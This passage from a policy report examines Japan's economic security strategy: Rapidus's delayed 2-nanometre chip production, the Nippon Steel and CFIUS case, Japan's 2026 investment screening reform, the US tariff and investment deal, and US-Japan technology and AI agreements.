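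*スクープ！／ラピダス「27年度量産」絶望* (2026), in the Japanese business magazine FACTA, says that Bloomberg had reported the SRAM delay and that the Jiji news agency had said Rapidus was struggling with its yield (the share of chips that work) and would probably miss its target of starting production between October 2027 and March 2028. METI denied both reports. On 13 November Akazawa cited an assessment by outside experts and insisted that the project was on schedule. The same day, according to DIGITIMES's *Rapidus社長明確表態 2奈米晶片最快2027年底量產* (2026), Koike said production would begin between late 2027 and early 2028.

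Less than three weeks later, the company changed its plan. It will still start making standard chips for products such as cars and robots in the second half of fiscal 2027, but high-performance chips for AI data centres will not reach full-scale production until fiscal 2028 or later, according to *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a Nikkei report of 3 December.

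The immediate cause is a delay to the process design kit, the set of rules and data that customers need to design a chip for a particular factory. Rapidus had meant to release a standard kit and a high-performance kit in fiscal 2026. It now expects to deliver the first as early as the start of 2027 and the second around 2028. According to a Reuters report retold in 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026), a company spokesperson blamed potential customers' rising technical demands as AI advances. This is plausible, since the high-performance circuits are more complex, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also drawing on Nikkei, says that Rapidus has problems with stable production and that its SRAM is well behind schedule, neither of which depends on what customers ask for.

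Rapidus can therefore say it is keeping the 2027 date, but only for chips it will probably make in small numbers. Large orders are more likely to come from AI data centres, and those customers have other options. TSMC has been mass-producing 2-nanometre chips for Apple since the summer of 2026, and Samsung also makes them. The delay makes it harder for Rapidus to meet its targets of positive operating cash flow in fiscal 2029 and a share listing in fiscal 2031.

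Finding customers may be as hard for Rapidus as making the chips. In July 2026 it had 60 potential customers, but none had committed to buying in volume (James, 2026, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*). It hopes to attract them by undercutting TSMC, charging about $20,000 per wafer, the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips (Shilov, 2026, *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC*). It also promises faster delivery for small orders. Low prices will be hard to sustain if the yield is poor, because the factory will have to process more wafers to get the same number of working chips.

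Some early demand may come from a project that the government is also funding. METI is offering Fujitsu and IBM Japan up to 76 billion yen to develop energy-efficient AI chips, and gmt8press' *The Japanese government will provide additional support of over 600 billion yen* (2026) predicts that they will have Rapidus make the chips. Such orders would give the factory useful practice but poor evidence of commercial demand, since the state would be supporting both the buyer and the seller.

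### Rapidus and Kumamoto

Jun Akabane, an economist at Chuo University, questions whether Rapidus would make Japan more secure even if it succeeded. At a Stanford seminar, described in APARC's *A Tale of Two Approaches to Revitalize Japan's Semiconductor Industry*, he compared Rapidus to the factory TSMC built with Sony and Denso in Kumamoto, in southern Japan. That factory makes older types of chips, from 12 to 28 nanometres, for products such as cars, industrial equipment and consumer electronics. Japanese companies can supply its materials and machines and buy its output. The shortage that began in 2020 showed how badly carmakers needed such chips.

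Rapidus has no comparable market at home. *Japan's Economic Security and the Semiconductor Industry*, a Stanford paper that makes the same comparison, says that Japan has almost no industry that uses 2-nanometre chips, so most of the customers will probably be American. Rapidus would use Dutch machines to make chips in Japan for mainly American buyers. The paper concludes that the project will not directly serve Japan's economic security strategy unless Japanese companies start to use the chips.

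The costs make this objection more serious. CSIS put the Japanese government's subsidy for the first Kumamoto factory at 476 billion yen, less than a fifth of what the state has now committed to Rapidus. Akabane also reported that critics of Kumamoto mainly object to Japan paying a foreign company. But in a shortage, the subsidy conditions matter more than who owns the factory, if the government enforces them.

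Defenders of Rapidus expect domestic demand to develop. Nishikawa, who was answering earlier critics, not Akabane, gave the example of a carmaker that needs a few hundred thousand advanced chips for self-driving vehicles. That is too few to justify the design costs that Apple can spread over 200 million phones a year. Rapidus aims to make design cheaper and faster for such customers, partly by using AI and by combining small, specialised chips in one package. Nishikawa also argued that Japan needs its own AI industry and that generative AI would greatly increase demand for advanced chips.

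He was right about AI demand, but so far it has mostly benefited companies that can already make the chips. His point about carmakers is harder to judge. Several of Rapidus's shareholders, including Toyota and Denso, are potential users, and the standard chips due first are meant for the kind of industry he described. But none of these companies had committed to a volume order by July 2026. A firm order from one of them would best answer Akabane.

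Another defence considers the needs of both allies. The Global Times article quotes the head of Grossberg, a Japanese consultancy, as saying that successful production at Rapidus will decide whether Japan can offer the world an alternative to TSMC. If a conflict over Taiwan stopped production there, a factory in Hokkaido could still supply Japan and the United States, and it would matter little that most of the buyers were American. Akabane's objection is therefore strongest if the aim is strategic autonomy, meaning keeping Japanese factories supplied, and weaker if the aim is a secure source for both countries.

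Strategic indispensability is harder to argue for Rapidus. TSMC and Samsung already produce 2-nanometre chips, so Rapidus would be a useful extra supplier, but customers could do without it. Japan has much stronger positions elsewhere in the industry. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat and develop wafers for EUV lithography, and four Japanese companies produce about 75% of the world's high-end photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical used in printing circuits. One criticism Akabane reported was that Rapidus could draw attention away from strengths like these.

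Joint research so far appears to help companies reach a prototype sooner, but to do much less to secure supply. Rapidus had no manufacturing history, yet it had working 2-nanometre transistors less than three years after its agreement with IBM. It still has to produce reliable memory, raise its yield and win orders, and the Albany partnership helps less with these. TSMC brought manufacturing experience to Kumamoto, though the chips it produces there are also much easier to make. Rapidus may still become a valuable reserve for both countries once it produces in volume, in fiscal 2028 at the earliest. If a crisis cut off Taiwan's chips before then, Rapidus could supply small batches of standard chips at most.

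## Tariffs, investment and AI agreements, 2025 to 2026

The 2021 proposals and the chip partnerships were both based on the assumption that the United States would treat Japan as a partner. That came into doubt in 2025, when Joe Biden blocked a Japanese steelmaker's purchase of an American one on security grounds in January and Donald Trump announced tariffs on allies as well as rivals in April. Japan responded mainly by making deals with the United States, but it also strengthened its own investment screening and worked more closely with other countries.

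### The Nippon Steel case

Nippon Steel announced in December 2023 that it would buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion. The purchase needed clearance from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies headed by the treasury secretary. CFIUS reviews foreign purchases for risks to national security and can refer a case to the president, who decides whether to block the purchase.

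Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel soon became a political issue. Chou and Sracic of the Hudson Institute, who favoured the deal, write that the head of the United Steelworkers union did not trust Nippon Steel to keep existing labour agreements, and that Biden wanted U.S. Steel to stay American-owned. According to Third Way's *Make the Deal—But Make it Better*, CFIUS could not agree on whether the purchase threatened national security, which left the decision to Biden. He blocked the deal on 3 January 2025, citing foreign control of a major steel producer and a risk to critical supply chains. *Biden Blocks Nippon Steel Deal* (2025), by the law firm Jenner & Block, notes that no president had blocked a Japanese investment before.

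Fortune (2025) reported that Japanese Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba asked Washington to explain the security concern and warned that the decision could reduce investment. After a second CFIUS review, Trump lifted the block. The purchase closed in June 2025, after the companies gave the US government a "golden share" that lets it veto some of U.S. Steel's decisions.

Igata discussed the case on the Japanese broadcaster NHK World in December 2024, when the purchase looked likely to be blocked. According to his research programme's summary, ESRP's *【TV Appearance】NHK WORLD-JAPAN "Global Agenda"* (2024), he warned that a block on security grounds might hurt America's credibility "more than we can imagine". He added that trust between states takes a long time to build but only a moment to break down.

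The reaction in Japan partly supports him. The U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Looking Past Nippon Steel* describes disappointment and distrust among Japanese corporate leaders, who pointed out that Japan was the largest foreign investor in the United States. The institute's *The Nippon Steel Decision Is Not About Japan* argues that the block did not show a lack of trust in Japan as a security partner. It cites a forum that the two governments created in 2024 to integrate their defence industries.

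Both accounts could be right, since Biden could trust Japan on defence and still block the deal for domestic political reasons. But that would hardly reassure a Japanese company planning an American purchase, because better security guarantees would not solve a political problem in the United States. Trump's reversal helped Nippon Steel, but it also suggested that the outcome depended heavily on who was president.

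### Japan's new screening system

Meanwhile, Japan was making its foreign investment screening more like the American system. On 29 May 2026, parliament passed amendments to the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, building on the earlier cut in the notification threshold to 1%. The Ministry of Finance says the aim is to encourage healthy foreign investment while preventing leaks of sensitive technology and protecting important services.

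METI and the law firm memo Debevoise's *Japan Expands Investment Screening Regime, Forms CFIUS-Like Investment Screening Panel* (2026) describe the main changes:

- A foreign investor who takes at least 50% of the voting rights in an overseas company may need clearance if that company has a stake in a Japanese one.
- Anyone who invests on behalf of a non-resident under a contract or similar arrangement counts as a foreign investor.
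- Investors who promise safeguards to get clearance must notify the government before changing them.
- The government can demand reports for up to five years on some deals that needed no prior notice, and can order investors to sell their shares if a serious security risk emerges.
- The ministers who review a deal must consult other parts of the government when they consider it necessary.

The consultation rule took effect on 5 June 2026. Most of the other changes will follow within a year. The cabinet still has to decide important details, including which past deals the government can reopen. The power to reopen deals could in principle cover a case like Tencent's purchase of Rakuten shares, which went ahead without prior notice.

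On 29 June Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi opened the Japan Foreign Investment Committee (JFIC), which she had promised in her campaign to lead the LDP. She told its first meeting that ministries must stop working in isolation. They are to share what they know about investors and check how a target company's technology fits into the supply of defence equipment and other important goods. Like CFIUS, JFIC brings agencies together, but the finance minister and the minister responsible for the industry still make the formal decision.

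The government had already acted under the old rules in April, when it recommended that MBK Partners, an Asian private equity fund, halt its takeover of Makino, whose machine tools are widely used by Japanese makers of defence equipment. Makino's board then decided not to accept the investment. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026) told clients that the government's recommendation was only the second of its kind under the law.

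The reform could also help Japanese investors in the United States. CFIUS can grant "excepted foreign state" status to a country that screens investment effectively and coordinates with Washington. Investors from such a country can avoid some mandatory filings, and CFIUS has no authority over their non-controlling investments and property deals. Only Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain have this status. Debevoise thinks the amendments, together with Japan's new national intelligence bureau, may strengthen Japan's case for it. But the status would not have protected Nippon Steel, because CFIUS can still review a purchase that gives a foreign company control.

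### The tariff agreement

Trump's tariffs created a wider problem than the steel case. In *How Japanese economic statecraft has shifted from promotion to protection*, Lichfield (2025) argues that the tariffs cast doubt on whether Washington still considered Japan its closest partner in Asia. Lichfield, who interviewed Japanese economic security officials for the Atlantic Council, found that Japan was more reluctant than the European Union to threaten the United States with its economic tools and hoped to rely on deals instead.

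In a July 2025 deal between the two governments, Japan obtained lower tariffs and agreed to invest $550 billion in the United States (about 82 trillion yen, according to one Japanese commentary). The table shows the tariffs in force that November, as listed by METI.

| Goods | US tariff on Japan | General rule |
|---|---|---|
| Most goods | 15% in total | Rate varies by country |
| Cars and car parts | 15% in total | 25% on top of normal duty |
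| Steel, aluminium and copper | 50% on top of normal duty | The same |
| Wood products | 15% in total | 10% or 25% on top of normal duty |
| Semiconductors and medicines | No new tariff yet | US investigation under way |

For most goods, "in total" means that the 15% includes the normal duty. An importer would therefore pay 15%, not 19%, on a product with a normal duty of 4%. If the normal duty was above 15%, the importer paid only that duty. Washington also promised to treat Japan no worse than other countries in any new tariff on semiconductors or medicines. Japan did better than Brazil or India, which faced additional tariffs of 50%, but no better than the European Union on cars.

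Under a memorandum signed in September 2025, the US president chooses the investments after receiving advice from a committee chaired by the commerce secretary. The two sides split the proceeds equally up to an agreed amount, after which 90% goes to the United States. Japan can raise concerns through a joint consultation committee, which METI says met that December. The projects focus on economic security, so they may strengthen supply chains that both countries use. But Igata and Glosserman had wanted the two governments to agree on priorities, and Washington has the final choice under the memorandum.

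Japan made the commitment under the threat of tariffs, so its size is poor evidence that Japanese confidence had recovered after the Nippon Steel case. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Economic security has become central to America's National Security Strategy* says that a US Supreme Court ruling in February 2026 partly constrained the use of tariffs as a geoeconomic tool. Three months later, although the threat had partly eased, the two governments were still carrying out the investment plan.

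American politics could still disrupt US-Japan cooperation. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and are preparing to investigate Trump administration officials. In *Japan should boost strategic autonomy regardless of U.S. politics* (Japan Today), Tobias Harris, an analyst of Japanese politics, warns that the Democrats may look for links between cabinet members' misconduct and the Japanese investments. He has no evidence of such links and does not predict that any will emerge.

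### Agreements on AI and other technologies

Japan and the United States signed an agreement on critical minerals and rare earths at their October 2025 summit. They also agreed to cooperate more on critical technologies and shipbuilding, according to a January 2026 report by the Japanese government's expert panel on economic security law. In October 2025 they also signed a memorandum on AI, quantum and other technologies, known as the Technology Prosperity Deal. In March 2026 the leaders again promised closer cooperation on advanced technology, including AI. The official Japanese summaries of the two summits mention no budget, project or deadline for this work.

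Japan, the United States and South Korea agreed in 2023 to connect their national laboratories. Under that agreement, they approved four joint research projects in February 2025, with support from all three governments. Japan issued research security procedures in December 2025, partly to maintain the trust that joint projects with G7 countries require.

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group that aims to build reliable supply chains for the semiconductors, computing power and minerals needed for AI. Japan is a founding member, along with South Korea, the Netherlands, Britain, Israel, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Takayama, in *Economic Security*, sees the group as part of Washington's move away from older bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. Pax Silica includes the three countries that dominate chipmaking equipment, whose cooperation Igata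 and Glosserman's deterrence plan needed, but it is not a joint threat to withhold that equipment from China.

By spring 2026, AI had also become an immediate security concern. Claude Mythos Preview, a model developed by the American company Anthropic, could find and exploit software weaknesses by itself. At a meeting on 1 May, Japan's economy minister asked major electricity companies to check their computer systems and report back in about a month. METI's briefing on the meeting cited an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which the model completed 73% of expert-level tasks that no model could do before April 2025.

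Some agreements deal with friction between the allies. Telecompaper's *Japan seeks closer ties with US FCC to overcome ICT export restrictions* reports that Japan and the US Federal Communications Commission recently renewed a 2018 memorandum and added consultations on measures such as American restrictions on foreign-made communications goods. The consultations give Japan a way to object to such measures but do not exempt its companies from them.

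### Igata's statements and his laboratory's partners

Igata discussed the steel case in December 2024 on the CNAS programme *Trump 2.0 and Security in Asia* (2024), before Biden's order, Trump's return to office and the tariff agreement. He called tariffs the biggest challenge of the coming administration and regretted that Trump seemed ready to use them against allies. He thought they could drive business out of the United States.

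Igata still called the United States Japan's most important ally in the region and said Japan had to work with it. But he added that this was "not just the only option" and that Japan should also contribute through other forms of cooperation, including multilateral ones. A limited search found no later statement by him on the tariff agreement, Japan's 2026 screening reform, the technology memorandum or AI policy.

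Igata's laboratory has continued to work with American partners. In December 2025, the laboratory and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's US branch held a symposium on the risks of frontier AI (the most advanced models). Igata moderated, and the three main speakers were Americans from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the research organisation MITRE and a centre that studies the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence. According to the Economic Security Intelligence Lab, the event was to consider how the two countries could set shared standards and test AI systems against deliberate manipulation. Ten days later, the laboratory invited the Japan Bank for International Cooperation's head for the Americas to speak about the tariff agreement.

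The laboratory also has partners outside the alliance. Its event with RAND covered minerals cooperation between Japan, the United States and South Korea, and it ran a forum on economic security with DSET, a Taiwanese research institute. Its exchanges with NATO included events for young people at the Osaka Expo in August 2025, where 70 students from 25 universities took part in a policy simulation. The OpenAI seminar covered how companies and governments could cooperate against misuse. Guests at these events give their own views, so the events show whom Igata works with but not which policies he supports.

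### Closer integration or a wider circle of partners?

The argument for closer integration starts with China's size. At a May 2026 discussion, published as Brookings' *Economic Security and Mega Chokepoints* (2026), the LDP legislator Keiro Kitagami said that China makes a third of the world's manufactured goods, so no country can protect itself or deter Beijing alone. Mira Rapp-Hooper, who advised Biden on Asia, said that mineral supplies are especially hard to replace because China produces more cheaply. New suppliers may need subsidies or guaranteed minimum prices for longer than most elected leaders stay in office, and several governments would have to pay at once. She gave the Trump administration "extraordinary credit" for taking up the problem with allies.

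A study group of Japanese and American scholars argues in a report for the Japan Forum on International Relations (JFIR, 2026) that American unpredictability is a reason for Japan to tie the two countries together more firmly. The group acknowledges that high tariffs and unilateral decisions have reduced trust in the United States, but argues that a less stable world makes cooperation outside defence more important. It proposes a joint "Golden Supply Chain Project", cooperation across the whole critical minerals supply chain and permanent arrangements for responding together to economic threats, among other measures. The group also sees a quiet consensus in favour of Japan in both American parties, which could help such arrangements survive a change of president.

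Integration may also give Japan more influence in Washington. *The impact of Trump 2.0 and Japan's response* (2025), from the Japanese foreign policy institute JIIA, cites Secretary of State Marco Rubio's position that countries would no longer get a pass "because they are allies". Washington would judge them by what they contributed, and JIIA thought Ishiba's visit had shown that Japan met this standard. The weakness of this approach is that Washington sets the standard and can change it. Japan had been a close ally and a major investor for decades when Trump threatened it with tariffs.

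Those who want Japan to have more strategic autonomy start from its vulnerability to outside pressure, which in 2025 came from the United States. Lichfield says Washington is increasingly prone to economic coercion, even against allies, and advises Japan to work more closely with the G7 and other like-minded countries. Harris expects Trump to remain unpredictable despite losing Congress, and thinks a Democratic president would also ask allies to do more. He wants Japan to be able to respond to threats on its own.

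Takayama recommends a practical version of this policy, "flexible reconfiguration of partners and alliances", beginning with the supply-chain early warning system that Japan has already agreed on with the United States and South Korea. Japan would then create similar systems with other countries in the Indo-Pacific and Europe, and partners would share scarce materials in a crisis. Having more partners would give Japan other options if one withdrew.

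The Japanese government has moved in this direction while keeping the United States at the centre. Between March and May 2026 it issued statements with Canada, France, Australia and the European Union that condemned economic coercion. The agreement with the EU also covers joint work to assess the risks of technology transfer. On 6 May G7 trade ministers, including the American one, said they were ready to deter coercion and act against it if necessary. Their position is close to Igata and Glosserman's call for collective deterrence, though the ministers did not specify which goods they would withhold or what would trigger a response.

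Kitagami pointed out that coordinating with more countries is slow because each government has its own interests, tolerance for risk and election timetable. European or Australian support could reduce Japan's dependence on Chinese minerals, but it would not replace the American military alliance or the American technology behind Rapidus. More autonomy would therefore be most useful as protection against pressure from Washington, and closer integration as a way to share costs that Japan cannot bear alone.

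Working with Washington and working with other partners conflict mainly when money is short or when the United States demands something that would damage relations with those partners. In his December 2024 remarks, Igata supported both but did not say which should come first when they conflict.
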